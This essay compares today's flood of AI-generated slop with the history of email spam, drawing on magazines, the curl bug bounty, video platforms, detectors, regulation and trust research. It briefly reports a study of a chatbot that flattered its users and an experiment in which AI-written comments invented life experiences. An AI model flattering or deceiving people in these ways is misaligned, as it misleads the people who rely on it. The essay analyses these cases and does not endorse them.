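The magazine reopened in March 2023 and received 14,805 submissions in 2025, as Clarke reported in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (2026). A program he wrote checks each story for signs that he mostly keeps secret, and moves suspicious stories to a separate queue that only he reads. He bans an author only when he is certain. If he is 99 percent sure, he rejects the story and marks the author for closer attention next time. He returns wrongly flagged stories to the main queue, and the magazine has published some of them. The mistake delays the author by between a few hours and a couple of weeks.

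In effect, Clarke reads his entire junk folder. False positives therefore do little harm to writers, but he says the checking has added a substantial amount of work. The program is meant to let the other readers carry on while he deals with the flood, and he says the magazine has since got through waves much worse than the one that made it close submissions. He can read everything the program flags because he gets about 40 stories a day, but no mailbox provider could read all its spam.

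The problem has also changed. In 2025 Clarkesworld received about 130 more stories a month than in 2024, and the number that Clarke suspected of AI help but couldn't prove rose by about the same amount. So the number of stories that raised no suspicion hardly changed. The first wave consisted of wholly generated stories, mostly from outside the United States. The newer ones come mostly from the United States and are increasingly written partly by people and partly by AI, which makes them harder to judge.

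Other magazines limited when people could submit. Uncanny Magazine's *The Uncanny Valley 62* reports receiving 2,800 stories in a single two-week window, nearly 200 a day, and names AI as a big reason. A short window gives editors a break for the rest of the year, but it doesn't reduce the number of stories arriving each day while it is open.

### Bug reports for curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and phones, cars and televisions all contain copies of it. In April 2019 the project began paying people who found security flaws in it, and it eventually paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. Somebody has to investigate every report, since ignoring a true one could endanger users, and showing that a plausible report is wrong can take a long time.

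By 2025 many of the reports sent to curl described flaws that didn't exist. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, began asking people whether they had used AI. According to LWN, that worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open another account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. Usenet's users had tried much the same remedies against Canter and Siegel, with similar results.

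In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the payments would stop on 31 January. He thought money was a large part of the attraction, but it can't have been all of it, because other projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no comparable rise.

What happened next has no parallel in the history of email spam, because the reports became good. Stenberg's figures work out roughly like this:

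| | Reports a week | Share that were real flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 2 | more than 15% |
| 2025 | about 4 | less than 5% |
| Spring 2026 | more than 7 | 15 to 16% |

In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was "not a problem anymore". Asked what the project had done, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending the payments may have driven away some of the worst reporters, but it can't be the main explanation if other projects saw the same improvement. Developers of Linux, Firefox and many other projects reported that improvement in an informal poll, according to daily.dev's summary of *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

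By these figures the project went from about one real flaw a month in 2024 to more than four in 2026, with no additional people to deal with them. On one day in May it received 18 reports, as many as it used to get in two months, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. In July it refused all security reports so that its developers could rest. Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while and knew of no serious harm from it. In October the project told people to report minor flaws in public, where others could help.

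Some of AI's critics advised Stenberg to "ignore the slop", by which they meant any report that involved AI. He replied that a real flaw is dangerous however somebody found it, and that he wouldn't call an accurate report slop. By then every report curl received involved AI to some extent, so a filter that rejected such reports would have rejected every report of a real flaw.

Developers still object to how the AI writes. Willison (2026) quotes Armin Ronacher's complaint about people who notice a real problem and then have an AI turn it into pages of confident guesswork. Ronacher would rather have only what the person saw: the command, the expected result, the actual result and the exact error. Stenberg asks for a short, human-written opening paragraph. He reasons that a reporter who can't write one doesn't understand the flaw well enough to report it.

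### Preprint servers and small forums

Preprint servers publish research papers before other experts have reviewed them. The largest, arXiv, relies on volunteer moderators who check papers only lightly. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles, which summarise other people's research, unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. The section was receiving hundreds a month, and most were little more than annotated lists of papers. An LLM can write such an article without anyone doing an experiment. Under the new rule, moderators don't have to determine who wrote an article, but researchers who write good ones now have to wait for peer review before most colleagues can read them.

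Small forums have even less help. Kyle Kingsbury, the moderator who described how LLMs make personal spam cheap, helps run a server on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers. People had to write an application to join, which used to be a good test of whether they were real. In a 2025 passage that Willison reposted, Kingsbury strongly suspected that a seller of market research, or a subcontractor, was using an LLM to study the server, write a plausible application, and then post text with links to the seller's reports.

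Kingsbury couldn't be sure, and a wrong guess "costs a real human being their connection to a niche community". Like a small mail server, the forum also receives too few of these applications to compare them.

Larger forums can miss AI accounts as well. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people debate their opinions. Some of the comments described life experiences the AI had made up. The forum had strict rules and active moderators, who learned about the experiment only after it was over. Willison called the comments slop even though the researchers had read each one before posting, which suggests that human review doesn't keep AI text from being slop if readers haven't consented to it and don't know that an AI wrote it.

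### Search, video and music

Search engines were fighting spam long before LLMs. According to Google, spammers began paying each other for links after its founders published their method of ranking pages by the links to them in 1999. Since March 2024, Google's rules have prohibited mass-producing pages to manipulate search rankings, whether people or machines write them.

There is some evidence that AI-written sites do badly in search. Foundation, a marketing newsletter, reports an analysis of more than 220 sites that published AI text on a large scale. Over half had lost at least 30 percent of their peak search traffic. But any site looks worse compared with its best month, and search engines also began answering more questions themselves, so filters don't explain the whole loss.

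Google has added its own unreviewed AI text to search results. For over a month in 2025, some people who searched for Clarkesworld saw an AI summary with the claim that the magazine published AI-generated stories. The summary stayed up despite many complaints, including some from Google employees.

On video platforms, spammers often run networks of channels that post slightly different versions of the same AI-made video. This defeats systems that look for copies, much as random text defeated early fingerprinting of spam email. *The Synthetic Gap*, by Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, describes a Google system called SAFE, which investigates groups of channels that may belong together. One AI program checks the videos for repeated scripts and telltale visual faults. A second examines the channels' devices, networks and upload times, and a third examines how the channels are connected. A fourth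 weighs these findings and decides whether one operation runs the whole group. If every channel used the same version of an operating system and uploaded within the same five seconds, for example, that would be strong evidence.

SAFE is closer to sender reputation than to a word filter because it evaluates the operator. It should therefore work against networks, but it won't find one person who posts slop from a single channel. It could also wrongly flag an honest company that uploads to twelve channels on one schedule, and that mistake could affect all twelve.

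According to the paper, SAFE shortened investigations in early use. In *Google's SAFE uses 4 AI agents to investigate YouTube slop networks*, Rijo (2026) points out that the paper includes no test results and never mentions Google Search, although some marketers had linked SAFE to Google's September 2026 spam update.

*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026) reports that a related Google system removed 130,000 channels in 50,000 groups over six months from a "major Online Video Platform", presumably YouTube. Another version of the paper, by Liu, Tan and Liu (2026), gives a false positive rate below 0.05 percent in a test on 16,250 suspected channels a week. At that rate, the system would wrongly flag at most about eight channels a week, even if nearly all of them were innocent. The two versions differ widely on how much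 staff time the system saves, with 83 hours in one and more than 1,100 hours a week in the other, so the figures warrant some caution.

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that most social platforms have extended their existing rules to cover AI material, and that 11 platforms listed penalties such as removing posts, restricting accounts and labelling misleading material. Labels that depend on the uploader's honesty have the same weakness as curl's question about AI and the old "ADV" subject lines, because the people whose material most needs a label are the least likely to add one.

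In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), people who handle abuse on online services said that AI let attackers outpace existing defences, and that their field had already been short of money and attention.

### Do platforms profit from slop?

Mailbox providers had good reason to remove spam. Spammers paid Gmail nothing, while Google had to store and scan their mail and risked losing users who saw too much of it.

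The incentives are different on a video platform. When YouTube shows advertisements with a video, it keeps part of the revenue and pays the rest to the channel, so a slop video that people watch earns money for both. YouTube can lose money if viewers get bored and leave, or if advertisers object to appearing beside slop. Google probably wouldn't have removed 130,000 channels if it cared only about advertising income. But those channels belonged to organised networks, and a platform has much less reason to remove slop that holds people's attention. A video recommender also learns largely from what people watch, including things they wouldn't have asked for, whereas Gmail's spam filter learns from complaints.

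YouTube has also used payment to discourage spam. In July 2025 it clarified that channels making mass-produced, repetitive videos can't share in its advertising revenue, a policy that cuts off this income without deleting the videos.

In music streaming, slop mostly takes money from other musicians. A service typically puts a fixed share of its revenue into a pool and divides it by each song's share of plays. If the pool is $1 million and there are 250 million plays, each play earns 0.4 cents. Someone who uses bots to play their AI songs a million times would take about $4,000, almost all of it from other musicians, while the service's own share stays the same.

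Deezer, a French streaming service, said in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 wholly AI-generated songs a day, 34 percent of all new uploads. They made up about 0.5 percent of listening, and up to 70 percent of those plays were fraudulent. Deezer labels the songs, keeps them out of its recommendations and doesn't pay for fraudulent plays.

The conflict of interest is strongest in advertising, where the abuser is also a paying customer. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Google suspended more than 4 million advertiser accounts for scam-related activity, but that figure doesn't show how much those advertisers had already paid Google.

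So the complaint that platforms profit from slop is partly right. Platforms have good reasons to remove slop that drives people away, but weaker reasons to remove slop that people watch or that someone pays them to show.

### AI-text detectors

The most obvious way to keep AI slop out is a program that recognises AI writing. Some detectors learn from examples that people have already sorted into human and AI text, as a Bayesian spam filter learns from sorted mail. Others use an LLM to measure how predictable each word is. LLMs tend to choose likely words, so these detectors treat predictable text as a sign of AI writing.

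People who write in a second language also tend to choose common words. In 2023, researchers at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly flagged 61 percent as AI-written. That July, OpenAI withdrew its detector, which had caught only 26 percent of AI text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human text as AI-written. These results support Clarke's conclusion earlier that year that no detector was reliable enough.

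The best detectors have improved a lot. In 2025 two economists at the University of Chicago, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, tested several and found that the best commercial one almost never flagged human writing as AI, while an older free one often did. Still, a 1 percent false positive rate would mean falsely accusing roughly 150 of Clarkesworld's authors a year, and a false accusation of cheating is worse than an email wrongly sent to the junk folder. Neither "human" nor "AI" is the right label for stories written only partly by AI.

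Like the old word filters, detectors judge the text alone. But a spam filter tries to predict whether the recipient wants a message, while a detector only estimates how somebody wrote it. These amount to the same thing for a magazine that accepts no AI writing, but not for curl.

### Provenance records

A provenance record helps people show that a file is genuine, so they don't have to rely only on looking for fakes. Under Content Credentials, a standard whose backers include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, a camera or editing program attaches a note saying how the file was made and changed, and signs the note with a secret key. As with DKIM, the signature no longer matches if somebody alters the file without updating the record.

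Files with no record are difficult to handle. A domain can use DMARC to have unauthenticated mail rejected, but nobody can set such a policy for photographs, because most cameras don't write these records and many websites strip them out. A newspaper photographer can use a record to prove where a picture came from, but slop makers can delete theirs. Text pasted into a form has no record at all.

### Fees, limits and vouching

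A submission fee has the same appeal as the proof-of-work puzzles that engineers once proposed for email, and similar problems. Suppose Clarkesworld charged $5 a story. In 2025 it sent 179 of its 14,805 submissions to a second round. If it bought half of those for $600 each (5,000 words at 12 cents a word), the average submission would earn $3.63. The fee would stop most of the slop, but honest authors would also lose money on average.

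Stenberg decided against charging people to report flaws in curl, but didn't rule it out for the future. Collecting small payments from around the world is a lot of work, some payers would demand their money back, and some people with real flaws to report wouldn't pay.

Limits on how much each account can submit barely inconvenience honest people, but they are easy to evade if new accounts are free. Stenberg would like to require accounts to be a certain age before they can report. Mailbox providers treat new domains similarly, and the rule would delay honest newcomers too.

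Vouching goes further by asking someone the community trusts to speak for a newcomer. arXiv has long required some new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, though a university email address was often enough. In January 2026 it stopped accepting the address alone, because students and staff can produce slop too. Some fiction editors have made a similar but less formal move to "trusted pipelines" of writers, according to Wildhouse Publishing's *AI and Book Publishing* (2026).

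An LLM can write a convincing application, but it can't easily supply a friend who will risk their own standing, so vouching is probably the hardest of these gates to get through dishonestly. It is also the hardest on newcomers, who may have talent but no contacts. Clarke accepts the extra reading because he wants unknown writers to be able to reach his magazine. Vouching is an even bigger problem for Kingsbury's server, since someone who joins a niche community because they know nobody like themselves has nobody to vouch for them.

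## How far the email precedent holds for AI

People who compare AI slop with email spam draw very different lessons from the comparison.

### Four lessons from the history of spam

In *AI Slop and Human Play*, the writer Virginia Postrel draws a hopeful lesson from email spam. She recalls that spam threatened to make email nearly useless around the turn of the century, until Bayesian filters arrived. At first people had to install them separately, but now every mail system has one and spam rarely bothers her. She suspects that AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, will identify and remove slop in the same way.

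An agent like this would have an advantage over AI-text detectors. Postrel gets many bad press releases and often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote them. She doesn't need to, because neither kind takes account of her interests. An agent that knew those interests could throw out both kinds and still keep good work made with AI. One of her examples of such work is a simulator that a New York writer built with an AI tool to show how rent rules affect different buildings.

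This is close to Paul Graham's plan for a filter that learns what one person wants. But blocklists, sender authentication and complaints from millions of other users helped Bayesian filters control spam. People who make slop could also run the same agent and rewrite their material until it passed, as spammers did with shared filters.

Rebecca Coyne, whose essay on spam policy appeared in Issues in Science and Technology, is more worried about the law. In her account, the weak CAN-SPAM Act replaced stricter state laws, activists stopped campaigning, and people came to believe that nobody could govern spam. She fears the same for AI. States have begun to write rules on matters such as discrimination in hiring, and Senator Ted Cruz failed to get a ten-year ban on state AI laws through Congress. President Trump then issued an executive order threatening to withhold federal broadband grants from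 states that keep AI laws deemed too onerous. OpenAI and the US Chamber of Commerce have complained of a "patchwork" of state laws, the word Senator Wyden used about spam in 2003.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill to override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The override covers laws on the development of AI (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026), so states may still be free to punish people who use it for fraud. The draft also requires audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, but House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In late October there was still no comprehensive federal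 AI law (Addicting Info, *Who gets to regulate AI?*). A month later the privacy group EPIC was arguing that no president or agency could erase the state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

Coyne's history is weak evidence that better laws would have stopped spam, since nearly all spam already broke even the lenient federal law. But her warning may fit AI better. Spammers hid behind false names and stolen computers, while the leading AI developers are a few large companies that are easy to find. Laws are much easier to enforce against such companies, so the country could lose more by overriding state AI laws than it lost by overriding state spam laws.

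Gamba and colleagues found that inboxes improved while users lost the power to challenge filters, and they expect the same pattern with AI agents. In November 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside services. Other large AI companies soon adopted it, and in December 2025 Anthropic gave it to a new industry body, the Agentic AI Foundation. Anyone can propose changes to the protocol, and the notes of its meetings are public. But the foundation's board, which controls the budget and membership rules, consists of companies in the top membership tier, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Users' groups have no formal place on the board, and people harmed by a decision have no formal way to contest it.

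This bears on Postrel's agent, because most agents run on their provider's servers, and the provider decides which services they can connect to. A provider that also owned a video site earning money from slop could stop the agent from hiding those videos without announcing a ban. Google did something similar to ad blockers. It never banned them from its Chrome browser, but it redesigned extensions so that they could no longer inspect and cancel requests as freely. Google cited security and speed, and it also sells more advertising than any other company.

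Gamba and colleagues recommend that agents keep records outsiders can inspect, that users' representatives get a formal role, and that people harmed by a rule be able to challenge it. Their forecast could easily be wrong, because the protocol is young and its discussions are far more open than those of the email industry's working group. But they point out that volunteers ran shared blocklists for eight years before that group existed, whereas agents had an industry body within about two years.

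The Australian blogger Russell Coker, in *Bad Criticism of LLMs (not AI)*, sorts complaints about LLMs into bad, weak and good ones. He counts fraud among the bad ones because he thinks it calls for better defences, such as banks checking transactions for suspicious patterns. He also dismisses worries about exam cheating and most worries about jobs. But he accepts the complaint about spam, and calls filling every channel with rubbish "a denial of service attack against society", after the attacks that send a website so many requests that real visitors can't get through.

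Coker reasons that communication used to take some effort, which limited how much of it there was. A business had to pay to be in the phone book, while an LLM can now fill hundreds of plausible websites for businesses that don't exist. In an earlier post, Coker predicted that this problem would be harder to solve than email spam, which he considers unsolved after 30 years.

His distinction between fraud and flooding is useful because a flood harms everyone who uses a channel, even if nobody loses money. But the two overlap, since one of his worries about flooding is that fraudsters will be able to target every corner shop as carefully as they now target chief executives.

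### Who stands between the abuser and the victim

An email reaches its recipient through a server run on the recipient's behalf, whereas a book, a video or a search result reaches people through a company that also works for the seller or the advertiser. Postrel's agent would give readers a filter of their own, but it wouldn't help a victim who isn't the reader. Coker, for example, imagines fake videos that show an employee behaving badly enough to be sacked. The employee's agent would never see the video sent to the boss, and Coker thinks even proof that it was fake might not save the job.

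Abuse is also easier to detect in email, because the person harmed by a spam message receives it and can report it. Someone who asks an LLM for a phishing email has no reason to complain, and the victim never sees the request, so the AI company gets no complaint to learn from and has to guess the purpose. A request for a polite note asking customers to use new bank details could come from a fraudster or from an accounts department that has just changed banks. The company's best evidence may be the user's behaviour over time, because an accounts department wouldn't request notes in the names of 300 different firms in one afternoon.

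Mailbox providers save money when they block spam, while video platforms can earn money from slop. AI companies fall in between. Fraudsters pay them just as legitimate customers do, so every ban loses them revenue, but a lawsuit or scandal could cost far more than a few subscriptions. They have much less reason to refuse someone who publishes a hundred unread books a month, because that is legal and uses a lot of their product.

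No one owns SMTP, so no one could expel a spammer from email altogether, and blocklists only helped each server refuse the spammer's messages. A company that runs an LLM on its own machines has more control than anyone had over email, because it can see the requests and close an abuser's account. The abuser can open another, but having to start again each time at least slows them down.

A company loses this power when it releases a model openly. Anyone can then copy the model and run it on their own computer, and the company can't recall the copies or make people install a safer version. Banning fraudsters from hosted models may push the determined ones towards released models, and the ban then hinders them only to the extent that the released models are worse.

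Gamba and colleagues want people to be able to run their own agents, so that no provider has the final say over what an agent may do. This would make misuse worse, because fraudsters would have the same freedom. They acknowledge that giving users more power can be dangerous when a user is planning an attack.

### What one miss costs

If a filter misses 1 in 1,000 of the 160 billion spam messages sent each day, 160 million reach people. Spread across four billion mailboxes, that is one message per mailbox every 25 days, which takes a couple of seconds to delete. Such a filter is good enough for advertisements. A missed invoice fraud does far more harm, but the loss is limited, and a bank can sometimes freeze the money.

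Coyne calls unregulated spam a nuisance and thinks unregulated AI could do far more consequential harm. The difference is clearest for misuse that is rare and could kill many people. Suppose that over ten years 1,000 people ask AI systems to help them make a weapon that could kill 100,000 people, and that one in 100 of those who get help goes on to use it. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones, but they show how the sum works:

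expected deaths = attempts × share missed × chance that help leads to an attack × deaths per attack

With a filter that misses 1 in 1,000 attempts, this is 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 100,000, or 1,000 deaths.

| Share of attempts the filter misses | Chance that at least one person gets help | Expected deaths over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10 |
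| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

"Expected deaths" is an average and can be misleading. In the top row, by far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies, but there is about a 1 percent chance that 100,000 people die. An email user would be delighted with a filter this effective, but most people would find the remaining risk of deaths intolerable.

Email filters also learn from the spam they miss, but nobody would accept learning that way for weapons. The calculation also assumes that each person tries once. If someone can reword a request 1,000 times, and each try has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, they have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Closing accounts limits repeated tries on a hosted model, but nothing limits them on a model the attacker runs at home.

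Making the filter stricter would block more innocent people. If an AI company received a billion requests a day and wrongly refused 0.06 percent of them, the rate at which Graham's filter lost wanted mail, it would turn away 600,000 innocent requests a day. If there were 100 attackers a year, that would be over two million wrong refusals per attacker. The company would have to check suspicious requests again with a slower, more careful system before refusing them.

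Besides getting past the filter, an attacker needs materials, skill and secrecy. Spam defences also had several layers, and card companies did things that no filter could. The other layers matter much more for AI misuse of this kind than they did for email, because a filter's usual error rate is too high here.

### Harm, and who bears it

Nobody has totals for the harms and benefits of AI, just as nobody had them for email. Coker objects to judging AI by its most shocking cases and wishes reporters would mention how common a danger is. A Wikipedia list of deaths linked to chatbots had 16 entries from 2023 to February 2026, while Australia alone had 308 homicide victims in 2003–04. This is a fair point about those deaths, although the list includes only cases that became public. It doesn't help us judge the risk of rare disasters. In the weapons example, ten years without an attack would be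 the most likely result even with a poor filter, so it wouldn't show that the risk was small.

Email users received the spam themselves, so their decision to keep using email was at least weak evidence that it was worth the trouble. But people who use an LLM to write job applications don't have to read the 500 similar ones that the employer gets, so widespread use of AI isn't evidence that it is worth the trouble for the editors and recruiters who receive the results.

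The loss of trust may also affect writing more than it affects AI. In the podcast episode *AI Slop Is Breaking the Internet. Can We Save It?*, Max Spero, whose company Pangram sells AI-text detection, told Derek Thompson that AI had written 29 percent of posts of 250 words or more on X and 41 percent of long posts on LinkedIn. These figures come from his own product, which he has an interest in promoting. He also said that good writing used to suggest effort, and that he now has to wonder whether the writer spent any time on it. People who write well without AI face the same suspicion.

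### What an AI label does to trust

Experiments support Spero's point about effort. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) showed 254 Americans one of two very short stories, both written by the LLM Claude. Some were told that the author was J. Taylor, an American writer, some were told that it was Claude, and some saw no author's name. They guessed that the story had taken 148 minutes to write when they thought a person wrote it, 75 minutes when they saw no name, and 6 minutes when they thought an AI wrote it.

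Yet readers liked the stories about equally. On a scale of 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.72 with the human name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with none, differences that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest penalty for AI. Opposite reactions may also have cancelled each other out, since people positive about AI were much more willing to recommend a story with Claude's name on it than people who were not.

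People judge each other more harshly for using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Andy Ober, 2025) reports on 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann at the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, trust fell when somebody admitted to using AI. Students trusted a professor 16 percent less if he used it for grading, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20 percent less. Trust still fell when people said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had checked it.

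These results fit together if a label mostly changes what people think of the author. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews earlier research, including one experiment in which a label didn't change how much readers trusted the text but made them think its author was less qualified and less hard-working. Similarly, in *From AI labels to trust*, labels made videos seem less authentic but didn't directly change how much people trusted them or whether they meant to share them.

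Labels sometimes have little or no effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people interacted with a chatbot that flattered its users. A notice that it was an AI made no measurable difference, perhaps because everybody already knew. A warning about the flattery lowered trust slightly but had little effect on how far people followed the chatbot's advice.

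*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found that people who saw unlabelled posts altered by AI trusted them no less by default. Since disclosing AI use lowers trust, this gives people a reason to leave the label off. However, Schilke found that people lose even more trust if somebody else exposes their AI use than if they disclose it themselves. He and Reimann's university also suggest that the loss of trust may fade as AI becomes ordinary.

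### How AI got a worse name than email

AI already has a worse reputation than email seems ever to have had. Max Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys of randomly chosen participants and found more people negative about AI than positive in all five. In Pew's survey of June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. In 2021, before ChatGPT, the ratio between these groups was about two to one.

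Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), a poll outside Roser's five, found more favourable views of AI. In early October, 46 percent viewed it favourably and 45 percent unfavourably, compared with 42 and 51 percent a month earlier. The poll also found that more people use AI every week than like it. Many email users in 2003 were similarly wary of email but kept using it.

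Misuse explains part of AI's bad reputation. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 percent of Americans said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing so on their own. But the question offered only those two choices, and people have other worries. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) puts the share who think so at 64 percent. Thompson suspects that people dislike AI mainly because others so often use it to make fakes. That seems plausible, but neither poll tests it.

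Part of AI's bad name may also come from how people assign credit. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), viewers tend to attribute unlabeled pictures they like to human artists, whoever made them. Readers sometimes attribute writing they dislike to AI. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Victor Dibia (2026) studied 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers. About 4 percent accused the book of being AI-written, and accusations appeared in every category, including gardening. The share was 35 percent for books about generative AI, though that was only 13 of 37 reviews.

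Some of these reviewers had real evidence, such as chatbot replies left in the text or an author who didn't exist. Others used "AI-generated" as a general insult for formulaic writing. Some of the accused authors probably wrote their own books, because most people are bad at recognising AI text. Dibia cites six experiments in which people were right 50 to 52 percent of the time.

If these habits are common, people credit human artists with AI's good work and blame AI for some bad human work. AI would then probably have a worse reputation than it deserves even if nobody misused it, although these two studies cover only pictures and book reviews. Email, by contrast, escaped much of the blame for its misuse because people blamed "spam" instead.

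### Objections that no filter can answer

Some people would object to AI even if nobody used it for spam. In December 2025 the organisation that runs the Nebula Awards for science fiction and fantasy published rules that seemed to admit books written partly with AI. After protests, it quickly disqualified such books. The novelist Foz Meadows, in *Against AI*, defended the ban against another member of the community who had asked for a more flexible rule.

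Meadows's main charge is that AI companies trained their models on writers' and artists' work without permission. Meadows calls this theft an "original sin" that has tainted every later version of the technology, "no matter how far removed". Even a perfect slop filter would not address this charge, or Meadows's complaints about the carbon emissions and water use of data centres. A filter could even add to another harm Meadows lists, the trauma of low-paid workers who look at violent material so that AI systems can learn to block it.

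Other items on Meadows's list are misuse that better defences could reduce, such as landlords using AI to fake pictures of flats. Meadows also argues that AI doesn't work, citing error rates of around 45 percent. That argument is much less convincing now, because by 2026 the curl project had too many accurate AI-assisted bug reports to handle.

In *Against Vibes Part 2*, William Bowman, a computer scientist who is also hostile to the AI industry, rejects the theft argument. He doubts that book publishers have lost money from AI training and thinks that copyright, which lasts for 70 years after an author's death, often does more harm than good. This is a better answer to a publisher than to a short-story writer, who didn't consent and now has to compete for an editor's attention with hundreds of machine-written stories. A filter can reduce that competition but can't fix the lack of consent,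 though payment or permission might.

Meadows's claim that the taint can never wear off is harder to defend. Plenty of railways run over land their builders took unfairly. Few people refuse to travel on them for that reason, though many would agree that the builders owed the landowners compensation, and perhaps that the builders' successors still do.

### Is the tool neutral?

Bowman also presents the view that a tool is neutral and only its users do wrong. If someone blocks your sinks and leaves the taps running, he says, the water isn't what harmed you. Likewise, the researcher who submits a thoughtless AI-written paper, rather than the model, is responsible for wasting the reviewers' time. People in his laboratory may use AI, but they must be able to justify every line they produce with it.

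This puts the blame on people who can change their behaviour, which is how most people think about spam. But Bowman also blames the AI industry for pushing AI into web search, customer service and policing, and argues that people have a duty to deny it power. He attributes these harms to the industry, not the technology.

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that machines can "embody specific forms of power and authority". He agreed that people should look at who builds a technology and why, but warned that stopping there implies that "technical things do not matter at all".

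One of his examples is a tomato-picking machine that researchers at the University of California developed. It was expensive and suited large farms, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. The design favoured large farms over small ones, even though everyone used the machine as intended and the researchers hadn't set out to harm small farmers.

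LLMs have a similar bias. They greatly reduce the work of writing text, but not the work of checking it to the same degree. The people who overwhelmed curl with accurate reports did nothing wrong, so Bowman's analogy of someone blocking a sink's drain doesn't cover this case. Bowman also complains about the concentration of power, saying that the only useful models cost billions of dollars to run and belong to the industry. If he is right, that concentration is partly a result of the technology. Openly released models weaken this argument, since people can run them without the industry's permission.

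Email wasn't neutral either. Its designers made it free to send and open to strangers, which favoured senders over readers. But some of these features could change. Server owners closed their open relays and mailbox providers began to require authentication, yet email stayed mostly open. Winner's argument therefore shows that the people who design a technology are responsible for their choices, as are the people who misuse it, but not that a technology is bad because it makes misuse easy.

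AI companies bear more responsibility for misuse than email's designers did, because they knew the history of spam before they started, can see what their customers ask for, and can change a hosted model at any time. Most Americans seem to hold them responsible too. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

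For an openly released model, nearly all of this responsibility lies in the decision to release it, because the developer can't take back copies that people have downloaded. With a hosted model, the developer can still cut off users who abuse it.
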